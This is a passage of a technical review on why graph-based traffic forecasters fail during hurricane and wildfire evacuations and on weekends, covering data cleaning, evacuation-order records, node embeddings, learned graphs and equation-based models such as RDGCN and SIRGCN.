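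The limit of 2,500 assumes that a lane carries about 2,000 vehicles an hour in an evacuation and that an open shoulder adds 25%. Since the detectors do not count vehicles on the shoulder, accurate readings should rarely approach the limit. The rule is strict, however, because one faulty hour can remove all ten days of data. In the Irma study, Rahman and Hasan instead replaced readings above 2,500 with estimates.

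Estimates of missing data can understate extreme traffic. Rafi and Hasan fill gaps using the detector's volume and speed readings and the hour of the day, and they limit each estimate to the range of values the detector recorded. If a detector returned blanks during the heaviest hour of an evacuation, the estimate for that hour could not exceed the highest flow the detector recorded at another time.

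The rule that removes detectors with flows below one vehicle is ambiguous. If it applies to individual hours, a single hour without traffic is enough to remove a detector, which makes the 40% rule for zero volumes redundant. The lowest flows in the test data, 6 vehicles an hour for Milton and 1 for Ian, fit this reading.

*TraffiDent* leaves out sensors missing more than half of their volume readings. For its forecasting test, it fills the remaining gaps with zeros, which makes a broken sensor look like an empty road. The released data keep the gaps, so other researchers can treat them differently.

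### Matching traffic to orders and incidents

A forecaster that uses evacuation orders needs the times when officials issued them, but the United States has no standard record of these orders. Anand and colleagues built a database by searching government websites, Facebook, Twitter and news reports for orders from 25 hurricanes. Florida describes the areas to evacuate by zone, while Louisiana often uses landmarks or highways. In 2016, South Carolina's governor announced that the state no longer distinguished voluntary from mandatory evacuations, so the researchers classed orders without a stated type as mandatory. In the database, 17 orders lack an announcement time, and many lack the time they took effect. For Hurricane Irma, it lists mandatory orders in 42 counties, while an official report lists 39.

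The database ends in 2022. For some of the 2024 hurricanes, Rafi and Hasan had to take order times from counties' social media accounts.

Small differences in definition can change a model's inputs considerably. One input to Rafi and Hasan's model is the time since the evacuation order, which could be counted from when the order was announced or from when it took effect. During Irma, those times were 29 hours apart in Brevard County and an hour and 40 minutes apart in Sarasota County.

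Evacuation order times are an even poorer guide to when people leave in fast-moving fires. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) describes the Eaton fire, which started near Los Angeles at 18:18 on 7 January 2025. Part of Altadena received no evacuation order until 3:25 the next morning. Both Florida studies assume that large numbers of people start leaving about 18 hours after an order, which would make no sense for the Eaton fire.

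Crash records also have to be matched to sensor data. In California, incident logs give positions in miles along a road, while sensors have coordinates, so Fan and colleagues converted one into the other and assigned each incident to a five-minute window. *CASTANET* (2026), which forecasts queues in Tokyo, marks the time and place of each registered accident with a 1 and every other time and place with a 0, so unreported crashes enter the training data as normal traffic.

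### Why one storm is a small sample

With 806 detectors and 120 hours, the Irma evacuation supplies up to 96,720 hourly readings. That sounds like plenty, but they all share one storm's path, timing and public response. A standard formula from survey statistics shows the effect. If any two of n readings have a correlation of ρ, they estimate an average only as well as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

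independent readings would. Suppose ρ is 0.1, an invented figure. The 96,720 readings are then worth about 10 independent ones, and doubling the number of detectors would hardly change that. Twelve unrelated storms of the same size would be worth about 120.

Real evacuations differ in ways that a model can't learn from one example. When Hurricane Irma's projected path shifted west, traffic fell at some upstream locations just before landfall, and Rahman and Hasan's retrained model overestimated the flow there. *The analysis of traffic data of wildfire evacuation* (Rohaert, Janfeshanaraghi and colleagues, 2023) shows that wildfire evacuations vary too. Speeds and flows on US Highway 101 fell only slightly during the Glass Fire evacuation, and background traffic (vehicles not involved in the evacuation) played a larger part than in the Kincade Fire.

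Overlapping disasters are especially scarce in the data because researchers tend to exclude them. Anand and colleagues left out Hurricanes Jose and Marco because their evacuation orders were hard to separate from those for Irma and Laura. But Rafi and Hasan's data for Hurricane Milton start on 1 October 2024, four days after the date they give for Hurricane Helene's landfall, so some of the "ordinary" traffic before Milton may have been people returning home after Helene.

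### Simulation, weekends and pooled events

Researchers can simulate as many evacuations as they want, but the results depend on assumptions about who leaves, when and for where. The simulation assigns these trips to roads and calculates the resulting queues. Some models assume user equilibrium, in which no driver could save time by switching routes. This assumption is more plausible for commuters than for evacuees in an unfamiliar jam. A forecaster trained on simulated data would learn these assumptions along with how queues behave.

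Sun and colleagues write that simulations "cannot truly capture" the patterns of a real disaster. They may be right, but researchers have rarely measured how much simulated traffic differs from real disaster traffic. *Investigating Traffic Resilience and Clearance Time in Hurricane Evacuations* (2026) notes that few simulation studies have checked their results against large-scale traffic records. Rohaert, Kuligowski and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic dynamics during the 2019 Kincade wildfire evacuation*, make a similar complaint about the data available for calibrating wildfire models. The shortage of real data therefore limits simulation too. Simulation is still useful for comparing plans before a storm, a task that Rafi and Hasan concede their own model does poorly.

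Sun and colleagues used weekends as a stand-in. Weekends supply plenty of real data, but they involve no mass detector failures, traffic on the shoulders or uncertain order times, so a model that performs well on them has not been tested on these problems.

Pooling past events seems the best of the three substitutes, because the data are real and vary between events. In Florida, errors levelled off once five or six hurricanes were pooled. *ReMoE* (2026) pools 18 US disasters from 2019 to 2025: eight hurricanes, four winter storms, two floods and four wildfires. It uses phone data on daily movements between census tracts and divides each tract's figures by its own weekday or weekend baseline, so that busy and quiet places can be compared.

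The data are too coarse to train an hourly road forecaster, and *ReMoE* smooths them further with a three-day moving average. If movement falls to 40% of normal for a single day, the smoothed series shows 80% for three days. Because the data mix types of disaster, they are also less useful than the total number of events suggests. A hurricane gives days of warning and a wildfire sometimes only hours, so training on the eight hurricanes may do little to help a model forecast traffic during fires.

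### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Recent datasets cover everyday incidents much better than disasters. The table includes *TraffiDent*, which first appeared in 2024, because its current version extends to that year.

| Source | Coverage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rafi and Hasan | Hourly traffic in 12 Florida hurricanes, 2016–2024 | One state; shared only after cleaning |
| *Dataset of traffic dynamics during the 2020 Silverado Wildfire Evacuation* | Californian detector data | One fire |
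| *ReMoE* | Daily movements in 18 US disasters | No road detectors |
| *TraffiDent* | 16,972 Californian sensors with seven types of incident, 2022–2024 | Mostly short incidents |
| Fan and colleagues | Sensors and incidents in three Californian counties, 2023 | One year |
| Wang and colleagues | Tokyo accidents, lane restrictions and closures, with causes that include earthquakes | Mostly everyday disruptions |
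| *CASTANET* | Speed, flow and queue length on 2,032 Tokyo road segments | Accidents only; queue lengths are estimates |

The coverage stated in *TraffiDent* needs checking. The paper reports three full years of data but gives 10 May 2024 as the end of collection, a date that may be left over from an earlier version.

The Silverado data come from the same state detector system as PEMS-BAY and most other Californian benchmarks. *Traffic Performance Indicators for Evacuation* (Janfeshanaraghi, Rohaert and colleagues, 2025) compares traffic before and during that fire's evacuation, using measures such as travel time ratio and jam time. Similar records could probably be extracted for other fires. The archive that Yin and colleagues assembled now runs through 2025, so it covers the dates of the Los Angeles fires that January, and its catalogues for that year list 19,672 sensors.

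For California, then, the shortage may be partly a lack of labels showing which readings belong to an evacuation. But a fire may affect only a small part of the network. The Kincade data, for example, come from just 24 locations. Yin and colleagues also caution that the archive's dates do not guarantee valid readings from every sensor, so anyone extracting evacuation data would first have to check that the detectors near the fire were still working.

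## What inside the models causes the errors?

The evidence is strongest for errors caused by node embeddings, which store information learned about each sensor during training. Short calculations show that learned graphs, calendar inputs and scaling can also produce large errors, but researchers have hardly measured how much each contributes under new conditions. The road graph is probably not the main cause, and it seems to have helped in evacuations.

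### Links between roads that share a rush hour

A learned graph adds links that training finds useful, whether or not a road joins the sensors. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, proposed this formula, which newer models still use:

learned graph = softmax( ReLU( E₁ E₂ᵀ ) )

E₁ and E₂ each hold one randomly initialized node embedding per sensor. Multiplying them gives a score for every pair of sensors, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Softmax then turns each sensor's row of scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row.

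Suppose sensor 1 is on a commuter motorway, sensor 2 is a mile further along it, and sensor 3 is on another motorway 30 miles away. On weekdays, sensor 3 slows down at 7:20 and sensor 1 at 7:30, while sensor 2 lies past a large exit and rarely slows. Readings from sensor 3 therefore help to forecast sensor 1, and training raises the score of that pair. The row for sensor 1 might end up like this:

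| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| e to the power of the score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Weight | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

On a Saturday, a crash slows traffic at sensor 3 to 20 mph while traffic at sensors 1 and 2 stays at 65. The graph layer's value for sensor 1 is a weighted average of the three speeds, 0.42 × 65 + 0.16 × 65 + 0.42 × 20, or about 46 mph. On weekdays a value of 46 comes just before a jam, so the later layers may forecast a jam at sensor 1, although the crash has no effect on its road. A plain average over sensors 1 and 2, which are connected on the map, would have given 65.

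The formula doesn't use current readings, so the weights are the same on a Saturday as on a Tuesday. Lee and colleagues instead calculate the embeddings from how closely current traffic matches earlier days and weeks, so the links change with conditions.

Softmax also gives weight to links that are meant to be removed. Wu and colleagues use ReLU to eliminate weak links, but e to the power of zero is 1, so a pair with a score of zero still gets some weight. The graph is therefore selective only when the strong links have large scores. In a network of 207 sensors, if one score is 3 and the rest are zero, the strong link gets only 9% of the weight and the other 206 sensors share 91%.

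The evidence that learned graphs cause errors in practice is indirect and mixed. In the tests a year after training, AGCRN and MTGNN usually lost more accuracy than Graph WaveNet, which uses the map as well as a learned graph. But STGCN, which has no learned graph, lost the most accuracy on the Californian counts in ST-OOD. On METR-LA weekends, MTGNN and STGCN each did better in one of the two settings. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the graph.

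### Which sensors influence a weekend forecast

Sun and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a tool that searches for the links and inputs that matter most to a prediction, to investigate which sensors an STGCN model trained on 12 weekdays relies on. For weekday forecasts at one target sensor, the three most influential sensors were nearby. For weekend forecasts, they were far away, "too far to drive within the prediction window".

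That distance is more plausible than it sounds, because the model's input spans the preceding hour. A car at 65 mph covers only 5.4 miles in the five minutes being forecast, but a slowdown recorded 40 minutes earlier at a distant sensor could have reached the target by now.

The published map shows one target sensor, with three influential sensors for each condition and no distances. Sun and colleagues write that the influential sensors are "often" close on weekdays, but they give no count. They also do not report whether the weekend forecasts at this target were worse. If traffic was flowing freely that weekend, most sensors would have had similar readings, so the ranking of the top three may have been nearly arbitrary.

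The finding is also not evidence about learned graphs, because STGCN uses a fixed one. Its graph and weights stay the same after training, so only the readings can have changed which sensors mattered. This can happen in any nonlinear network, because changing one input may have a large effect at some traffic levels and almost none at others.

Explanation tools can be unreliable. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) analysed how faithful and stable these tools are and found little systematic earlier work on the question. *GRAFT* (2026) measured how far its explanations agreed when the network was retrained from different random starts. Agreement, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, ranged from 0.11 to 1.00. Two lists of three sensors with one in common would score 0.2. *LogicXGNN* (2025) reports similar instability in two other explanation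 tools. Neither paper tested traffic models, but both give reason to repeat an analysis like this one over several training runs.

The problem is worse on weekends. *D4Explainer* (2023) argues that explanations become unreliable when they involve graphs unlike those in training, because the network behaves unpredictably on them. GNNExplainer tests altered versions of the input, and weekend input is already unfamiliar before the tool alters it. The analysis examines the inside of a model directly, but it is too small and uncertain to establish a cause. Repeating it for all 207 sensors and several training runs would be much more informative.

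### The weekend entry that training never updates

Some forecasters look up a learned vector for the day of the week. Martin and colleagues include STID and the graph-based D²STGNN in this group. The lookup table has seven entries with random starting values, and each training example changes only the entry for its own day. If the training data contain no weekends, the Saturday and Sunday entries keep their random values. At most, a setting such as weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, pulls them towards zero.

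*SGRU* (2024) adds time and node embeddings directly to the transformed readings. A day-of-week embedding can enter a network in the same way. With one number in place of each vector, the first layer computes

value = w x + b + n + d

where x is the latest reading in standard deviations from the mean, w and b are learned weights, n is the sensor's entry and d is the day's entry. Let w be 1, b and n be 0, and x be 0.5. If training has set the Tuesday entry to 0.2, the value on a Tuesday is 0.7. If the Saturday entry happened to start at 0.9, the same reading gives 1.4 on a Saturday. To the later layers, this looks like traffic that is busier by 0.7 standard deviations, or 70 vehicles if the standard deviation is 100. Had the entry started at −0.5, the value would have been 0, and traffic would have looked 70 vehicles quieter.

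Two copies of a model could therefore make the same forecasts for every Tuesday but different ones for every Saturday. Real embeddings have many numbers and pass through several nonlinear layers, so the error would not be a constant offset. It would be small if all the entries started close to zero and the weekday entries stayed close to zero during training.

This mechanism follows from how training works, but no one has measured how much error it causes. It cannot explain the main results so far, because the rival models in Sun and colleagues' weekend experiment used only past speeds, and the ST-OOD models trained on periods that included every day of the week. A simple check would be to train several copies of a model from different random starts and see whether their weekend forecasts diverge.

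During an evacuation, the entries cause errors because training updated them on a different kind of traffic. In a model with an entry for each hour of the day, the 3 am entry represents empty roads, so it will tend to lower the forecast even when the outbound lanes are full.

### What a node embedding stores

Two sensors can show the same readings and then diverge, for example when one road jams every morning and the other recovers. A network that applies the same weights to every sensor needs a way to tell them apart. *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2023) describes node embeddings as a lightweight substitute for training a separate model for each sensor. Adding them to a simple graph network cut its MAE from 3.35 to 3.07 mph on METR-LA and from 1.72 to 1.58 mph on PEMS-BAY. On PEMS-BAY, the number of parameters rose from 47,100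 to 61,600. Giving each sensor its own input and output layers instead took 528,000 parameters and worked less well.

Node embeddings help partly by storing each node's routine. Cini and colleagues trained a network on data from electricity customers and encouraged the customers' embeddings to form five clusters, which had clearly different weekly patterns of use. A road sensor's embedding might similarly store the road's tendency to jam at eight in the morning. But the embedding stays the same on a Saturday or the first day of an evacuation, when the routine no longer holds.

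Embeddings also make it easy to overfit the training data. *Efficient Traffic Forecasting on Large-Scale Road Network by Regularized Adaptive Graph Convolution* (2025) found that they account for most of the parameters in models such as STID and STAEformer, which use them as extra inputs. It recommends constraining the embeddings, because constraining only the learned graph does not remove this overfitting.

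Removing the embeddings or refitting them on recent data recovered much of the accuracy lost to changes over several years, which is direct evidence that the embeddings contributed to that loss. Applying the same explanation to weekends and evacuations is only an analogy. Unlike the slow changes, these are temporary, and an operator who deleted the embeddings to handle them would lose accuracy on every ordinary day.

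### Surges beyond the training range

Before readings enter a network, researchers usually subtract the training mean and divide by the training standard deviation. The resulting z-score has no upper limit, but the outputs of many functions inside the network do. Graph WaveNet passes its inputs through tanh, which levels off at 1, and multiplies the result by the output of a second function that also levels off at 1. The output of an LSTM, such as the one in the Hurricane Irma model, has similar limits.

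To see the effect, suppose the training data have a mean of 1,000 vehicles an hour, a standard deviation of 500 and no reading above 2,000. A tiny network has learned to forecast steady traffic with

forecast = 1,000 + 500 × 2.5 × tanh(z/2)

| Latest reading | z | tanh(z/2) | Forecast | Error if flow stays steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.46 | 1,578 | 78 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.76 | 1,952 | −48 |
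| 3,000 | 4 | 0.96 | 2,205 | −795 |
| 4,000 | 6 | 1.00 | 2,244 | −1,756 |

The forecasts are reasonable within the training range, but they cannot exceed 2,250, however high the readings go. In larger networks, connections that carry a layer's input around the tanh can soften this limit, depending on where they lead.

ReLU networks have no such ceiling on their output. As inputs move beyond the training range, their forecasts eventually follow a straight line, whose slope depends on what the network learned near the edge of that range. If the busiest hours in training usually came just before a decline, the network may forecast an even steeper decline from 3,000 vehicles, but it could equally forecast too much traffic.

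This argument is based on how the functions behave, and extrapolation may not explain much of the error in the Irma evacuation. Busy motorways come close to their maximum capacity in ordinary rush hours, and the standard deviation of flow was roughly the same in the evacuation as on ordinary days. Most readings were therefore probably within the range seen in training across all detectors, but they occurred in new combinations, such as rush-hour flow on a rural road at night. Extrapolation is a greater risk at normally quiet detectors if the model scales each detector separately. It is an even weaker explanation for the errors on weekend speeds, since free-flowing traffic is common on weekdays too.

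Sun and colleagues speculate about a related cause, that ordinary networks depend on absolute speeds, which change more between regimes than the way traffic responds to differences in speed. Their experiment compared whole models, so it cannot separate this effect from the others.

One remedy for changes in level is to rescale each input window by its own statistics and reverse the step after forecasting. *RiskTraf* (2026) describes several versions, including RevIN. After rescaling, a rise from 2,800 to 3,000 vehicles gives the network the same input as a rise from 280 to 300. This removes the need to extrapolate, but it also removes the sign that traffic on the busier road may be about to break down. Rescaling also doesn't correct for a change in the daily pattern, which is probably why Chronos-2 and TimesFM did worse on San Diego weekends despite using it.

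### Why training favours the common pattern

Suppose the same input window occurs 100 times in training. In 95 cases a jam follows, with speeds of 30 mph, and in five cases the road clears to 60 mph. If the network cannot tell the cases apart, squared-error training leads it to forecast the mean:

0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 60 = 31.5 mph

The forecast is off by 1.5 mph in the common case and by 28.5 mph in the rare one. Training on absolute error, as Wu and colleagues did for Graph WaveNet, gives the median, 30 mph, so the rare outcome has no influence on the forecast. Sun and colleagues use the same two facts about means and medians in their proofs.

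Training on squared error would give rare conditions more weight than training on absolute error would. In the earlier example of a model that fails in 1% of hours, those hours account for a third of the total squared error but only 7% of the total absolute error. Conditions absent from the training data contribute nothing to either loss, so changing the loss may help with crashes and occasional storms but not with a first evacuation.

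A forecaster that receives earlier days as input can also follow them too closely. Lee and colleagues describe a case where traffic at one Californian sensor differed from both the previous day and the previous week. The forecasts from LHMformer, which uses a full day of history, shifted towards the daily pattern and were poor. Lee and colleagues' own model reduces the influence of past days that do not resemble current traffic. Removing this step raised its MAE by 2.5% to 7.9% on four datasets. This is direct evidence that unsuitable history increases error, but it comes from ordinary test data, where most days resemble the week before.

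### Is the graph itself at fault?

On ordinary tests, the graph adds less than the name "graph-based" suggests. In an August 2026 audit, Martin and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each sensor, using its last 12 readings and the time of day. The table compares the linear models' MAE with published results for Graph WaveNet and for STID, which has no graph. MAE is in mph in the first two rows and in vehicles per five minutes in the rest.

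| Dataset | Linear, each sensor alone | STID | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.75 | 3.12 | 3.03 |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| PEMS03 | 17.08 | 15.33 | 14.59 |
| PEMS04 | 22.01 | 18.35 | 18.80 |
| PEMS07 | 24.52 | 19.61 | 20.44 |
| PEMS08 | 17.90 | 14.21 | 14.67 |

The linear model's error is 17% to 30% higher than Graph WaveNet's, so a neural network clearly helps. But STID beats Graph WaveNet on four of the six datasets, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from nonlinear layers and node embeddings. The comparison slightly favours STID because it also receives the day of the week as an input.

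The audit also measured the partial correlation between a sensor's future readings and its neighbours' earlier readings, controlling for the sensor's own reading at that earlier time. This correlation was fairly small on the traffic datasets but persisted over many time steps. It captures only linear relationships with immediate neighbours, so it probably misses some of what a graph network can use.

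A wrong graph may do little harm on an ordinary test. In *General Semantic Knowledge Infusion for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting*, thor Straten, Wölker and colleagues (2026) trained six forecasters on vehicle counts from 716 San Diego sensors, then replaced the road graph with random links of the same density. The table gives the average MAE over 11 runs. STTN relates sensors through attention.

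| Model | Road graph | Random graph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 20.91 | 20.13 | −3.7% |
| DCRNN | 30.84 | 27.12 | −12.1% |
| Graph WaveNet, fixed graph only | 19.15 | 19.45 | +1.6% |
| Graph WaveNet, with learned graph | 18.32 | 18.72 | +2.1% |
| D²STGNN | 20.82 | 18.07 | −13.2% |
| STTN | 19.27 | 19.16 | −0.6% |

Four of the six models did better with random links. DCRNN's result is weak evidence because its error varied very widely between runs, but D²STGNN's improvement is large and its runs were consistent. These results are hard to reconcile with *Incrementally Improving Graph WaveNet Performance on Traffic Prediction* (2019), which calls a distance-based graph a much better starting point than a random one.

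A possible explanation is that random links give each sensor a sample of traffic across the whole network. On a normal weekday, knowing that many roads are filling up is useful almost anywhere. In an evacuation, when one direction is jammed and the other nearly empty, the same sample could mislead. thor Straten and colleagues tested only on ordinary data, so their results do not show which graph is better when test conditions differ from training.

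How a layer uses its graph also affects its errors. In Martin and colleagues' simulations, neighbours affected each other after a delay of one to ten steps. T-GCN, which mixes a sensor's own reading with its neighbours' through shared weights, did far worse on average than a linear model without a graph. Giving the sensor's own reading separate weights recovered 84% of the greatest possible gain from using the graph. Real queues also take time to travel, so some failures that seem to be caused by the graph may come from this mixing.

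The argument for map-based links is that they describe relationships that persist when conditions change. A queue grows backwards along the road on a Tuesday, on a Sunday and in an evacuation, whereas traffic on two distant roads stops rising and falling together once commuters stay at home. Some results support this argument. Map-based links made forecasts of sudden events in the San Francisco Bay Area more accurate, and they reduced the errors during Hurricane Ian, though by far too little to prevent the failure.

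Map-based links also work for sensors that were absent from training, for which a learned graph has no embeddings. Cini and colleagues trained a network on three Californian datasets and tested it on a fourth. Before any adjustment, its error was 11% to 38% higher than after retraining on a week of local data. The test covered only ordinary conditions, but it shows that some of what a network learns about linked roads still applies in new places.

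A graph based on road distances can also cause errors. *Incrementally Improving Graph WaveNet Performance on Traffic Prediction* gives the example of two nearby one-way roads in opposite directions, which such a graph may link strongly even though neither helps to predict the other. Lee and colleagues keep the real road links but weaken those between sensors whose recent readings differ. This should help with opposite carriageways in an evacuation. But it could do harm at the end of a growing queue, where it would weaken the link between a sensor in jammed traffic and its neighbour in free-flowing traffic just when that link matters most. When Lee and colleagues removed the weighting from both their road graph and their learned graph, MAE rose by 6% on PEMS03 but by about 1% on the other three datasets.

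Researchers could test directly whether the graph is a cause of the failure or one of the few parts of the model that still work. They would train the same network with a map-based graph, a learned graph, random links and no links, holding everything else fixed, then compare the errors on weekends or an evacuation absent from training.

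## Does building known traffic or epidemic equations into the model help?

Built-in equations make a forecaster small, quick to train and less sensitive to the choice of training data. They clearly help when sensors are scarce. There is less evidence that they reduce errors under conditions absent from training, and the theorem that appears to show this proves much less.

### A part that stays the same and a part that changes

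A road map shows which sensors can affect each other but leaves the form of the effect to training. Sun and colleagues fix the form too, using equations from traffic and epidemic research. They split the change from one reading to the next into two parts:

X(t+1) = X(t) + F + G

F depends only on the latest readings at a sensor and its direct neighbours. It describes local effects, such as a queue reaching the next sensor, and Sun and colleagues assume it is the same in every regime. G depends on earlier readings and on distant places. It describes wider patterns, such as commuters filling the roads from seven in the morning, and changes with the regime.

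A standard graph-based forecaster learns F and G together, usually from 12 readings per sensor. Sun and colleagues' models learn only F and forecast X(t) + F from the latest reading. Because they never learn the weekday G, they can't wrongly apply it on a Saturday, but they also can't use it on a Tuesday, when it would help.

### One step of the traffic model

For traffic, F comes from a reaction-diffusion equation that earlier researchers used to reproduce speeds and congestion from few observations. Write xᵢ for the latest speed at sensor i. RDGCN forecasts

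x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + Σ ρᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) + bᵢ + tanh( Σ σᵢₖ (xₖ − xᵢ) + cᵢ )

The diffusion sum runs over neighbours j in the direction of the road, and the reaction sum inside the tanh runs over neighbours k in the opposite direction. Training sets the weights ρ and σ for each link and the biases b and c for each sensor.

Suppose the speed at a sensor is 60 mph. A neighbour along the road reports 40 mph and has a weight of 0.1, and one in the opposite direction reports 50 mph and has a weight of 0.05. With no biases, the forecast is

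60 + 0.1 × (40 − 60) + tanh(0.05 × (50 − 60)) = 60 − 2 + tanh(−0.5) ≈ 57.5 mph

The slower traffic on both sides pulls the forecast down. *On the generalization discrepancy of spatiotemporal dynamics-informed graph convolutional networks* justifies the two terms by how drivers behave. Drivers avoid a jam by taking neighbouring links, which spreads congestion along the road, and a road surrounded by congested roads is likely to become congested too. Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so if the model works in mph, the reaction term can change the forecast by at most 1 mph per step, however slow the traffic is at that neighbour.

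Sun and colleagues tested only a single step, which covers five minutes. To forecast an hour ahead, an operator would have to apply the equation 12 times, feeding each forecast into the next step, so errors could build up.

### The influenza model

SIRGCN uses the SIR equations, which divide a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered. Its forecast of the number of infectious people is

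Î(t+1) = I(t) + K I(t) − γ I(t)

where γ is the share of infectious people who recover in a week. The matrix K gives the new infections. It depends on each place's infection rate, the number of people still susceptible and the fraction of residents who travel between places. The model links places that have flights between them.

A made-up example with one place shows how an epidemic equation can help in a season absent from training. Suppose 100 people are infectious, and each week each of them infects 0.4 others and 30% recover. The forecast for the next week is 100 + 40 − 30 = 110 infectious people. Once half of the susceptible people have caught the disease, each infectious person infects only 0.2 others, so the forecast from 100 infectious people is 100 + 20 − 30 = 90. The equation therefore produces a decline even if the model has never trained on one. This may be why SIRGCN followed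 falling case numbers better than EpiGNN in the test on unseen seasons.

Case records do not show how many people are susceptible, so Sun and colleagues have to assume a number. They set each region's population to ten times its average yearly cases and assume that 10% of that population is susceptible at the start of an epidemic, so the starting number equals one average year's cases. In a season twice as large as usual, the model would run out of susceptible people about halfway through.

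Sun and colleagues also treat travel inconsistently. They give travel patterns as an example of what may change between regimes, but SIRGCN learns the travel fractions as part of F, which is supposed to stay the same.

### Size, training data and ablations

RDGCN has 872 weights on METR-LA, compared with 458,865 for STGCN. One pass through the training data takes 0.03 seconds for RDGCN and 0.56 seconds for STGCN. On the Japanese data, SIRGCN has 181 weights, compared with 4,272 for ColaGNN and 16,875 for EpiGNN, but all three take about the same time to train.

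RDGCN's small size probably explains why its weekend error hardly changed in the data-volume test as the training data grew from 20% to 100% of the available weekdays. Sun and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one for an operator with only a few weeks of data. But it also means more data can't improve the model much, because it has so few weights to fit.

To see whether RDGCN needs both terms, Sun and colleagues trained versions with only diffusion or only reaction on 12 weekdays and tested them on weekends. Each single-term version did worse than the full equation in at least one period of the day, but the full equation was not always the best of the three. They suggest that neither process operates when traffic flows freely, because speeds at neighbouring locations then have little effect on each other.

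The influenza ablation made less difference. Replacing a single national infection rate with one for each US state lowered the MAE from 42 to 41 cases. In Japan, using separate rates for each prefecture lowered it from 344 to 342.

Neither ablation isolates the benefit of using a known equation, because RDGCN differs from its rivals in at least three other ways: it is very small, it uses only one past reading, and it starts from the latest speed and adds a correction. A linear model that shared these three features but was not based on traffic theory might do just as well. Adding a learned G to RDGCN would also have tested the main claim directly. If the claim is true, that version should do better on weekdays and worse on weekends.

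### What the theorem proves

Sun and colleagues support their approach with a proof about the gap between a model's errors in the two regimes. For a set H of models that fit their training target closely, they define the discrepancy as

disc(H) = the largest value, over all h in H, of | source error of h − target error of h |

In the earlier notation, this is the largest difference between A and B, ignoring its sign. The proof compares full models, which learn F + G, with models that learn only F. It makes these assumptions:

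- Both regimes have the same distribution of inputs and the same F, and only G differs. Write Gₛ for G in the source regime and Gₜ for G in the target regime.
- Some full model can fit F + Gₛ perfectly, and some F-only model can fit F perfectly.
- The distribution of Gₛ is symmetric about zero.
- The error measure obeys the triangle inequality, as MAE does and mean squared error does not.

Theorem 3 then states that

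disc(F-only models) ≤ disc(full models)

Let h be any model's forecast, with the argument X(t) omitted from every term. Its absolute error is |h − F − Gₛ| in the source regime and |h − F − Gₜ| in the target regime. By the triangle inequality, these differ by at most |Gₛ − Gₜ|, so no model's gap can exceed the average of |Gₛ − Gₜ|. A full model that has perfectly learned the source regime forecasts F + Gₛ. Its source error is zero and its target error is the average of |Gₛ − Gₜ|, so it has the largest possible gap, and no F-only model can have a larger one.

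But the same argument holds for every forecaster. Neither a persistence forecast nor a model that always forecasts 60 mph can have a larger gap than the perfect full model. The inequality doesn't depend on the built-in equation being right or on Gₛ being symmetric. Symmetry matters only for a separate lemma that training an F-only model on source data recovers the true F. The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer a traffic equation to any other forecaster that ignores G.

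### A smaller gap can come with a larger error

An operator cares about the error in the new regime, and a small gap doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose G is +2 or −2 mph with equal chance in the source regime, and the full model can tell from earlier readings which one is coming. The full model then has a source MAE of 0, and the F-only model has one of 2. In the target regime, G is some multiple of its source value:

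| G in the target regime | Full model, source → target MAE | F-only model, source → target MAE | More accurate in the target regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × source | 0 → 0.4 | 2 → 1.6 | Full |
| 0.5 × source | 0 → 1.0 | 2 → 1.0 | Equal |
| Zero | 0 → 2.0 | 2 → 0 | F-only |
| −0.8 × source | 0 → 3.6 | 2 → 1.6 | F-only |

In the top row, both models have a gap of 0.4, as the theorem allows, but the full model is four times as accurate in the new regime. Its error rose while the F-only model's fell, but its error was much lower to begin with. In the bottom row, G has reversed its sign, so the full model corrects its forecasts in the wrong direction and has more than twice the F-only model's error. The two models are equally accurate when G keeps half of its original size, so omitting G improves accuracy only when less than half of it remains in the new regime.

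*On the generalization discrepancy of spatiotemporal dynamics-informed graph convolutional networks* adds a theorem for squared error that comes closer to what an operator needs. It assumes that the product of Gₛ and Gₜ is zero or negative on average, so the source pattern is either irrelevant or misleading in the target regime. In the paper's example, traffic two links away from a sensor helps to raise speeds at the sensor in the morning rush and lowers them in the evening, when the flow reverses. Under this assumption, a perfect F-only model's error in the target regime is also at least as low as the full model's. Its squared error is the average of Gₜ², while the full model's is the average of Gₛ² + Gₜ² − 2GₛGₜ.

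That assumption probably doesn't hold for weekdays and weekends as a whole. Traffic builds up during the day and eases at night on both, so part of the weekday G should still be useful on a Saturday. An evacuation that fills the outbound lanes overnight fits the assumption better.

The calculation also assumes that both models are perfectly trained. With only 12 days of data, a network with hundreds of thousands of weights may learn G badly, and an F-only model could then predict better even if most of G still holds. The shortage of data may be the better argument for RDGCN.

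### Do the assumptions hold on real roads?

The assumption of identical inputs matters for F as well as G, and weekends meet it only loosely. If the speeds at two neighbouring sensors never differed by more than 2 mph in training, link weights of 0.1 and 0.3 would give forecasts at most 0.4 mph apart, so it would be hard to tell from the data which weight is right. When a jam makes the speeds differ by 30 mph, the same weights give forecasts 6 mph apart. A model trained on data from midnight to 4:00 may therefore have the right equation but badly estimated weights.

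Sun and colleagues check the symmetry of G by plotting RDGCN's own errors, which are centred on zero in each dataset. The check is weak because training adjusts the biases until the errors are roughly centred, whatever the true G is. If a training block covers the start of the rush hour and speeds fall from 65 to 35 mph over its 48 steps, the biases could absorb the average fall of about 0.6 mph per step. Part of the weekday pattern would then be in F, and the model would expect the same fall on a Sunday afternoon.

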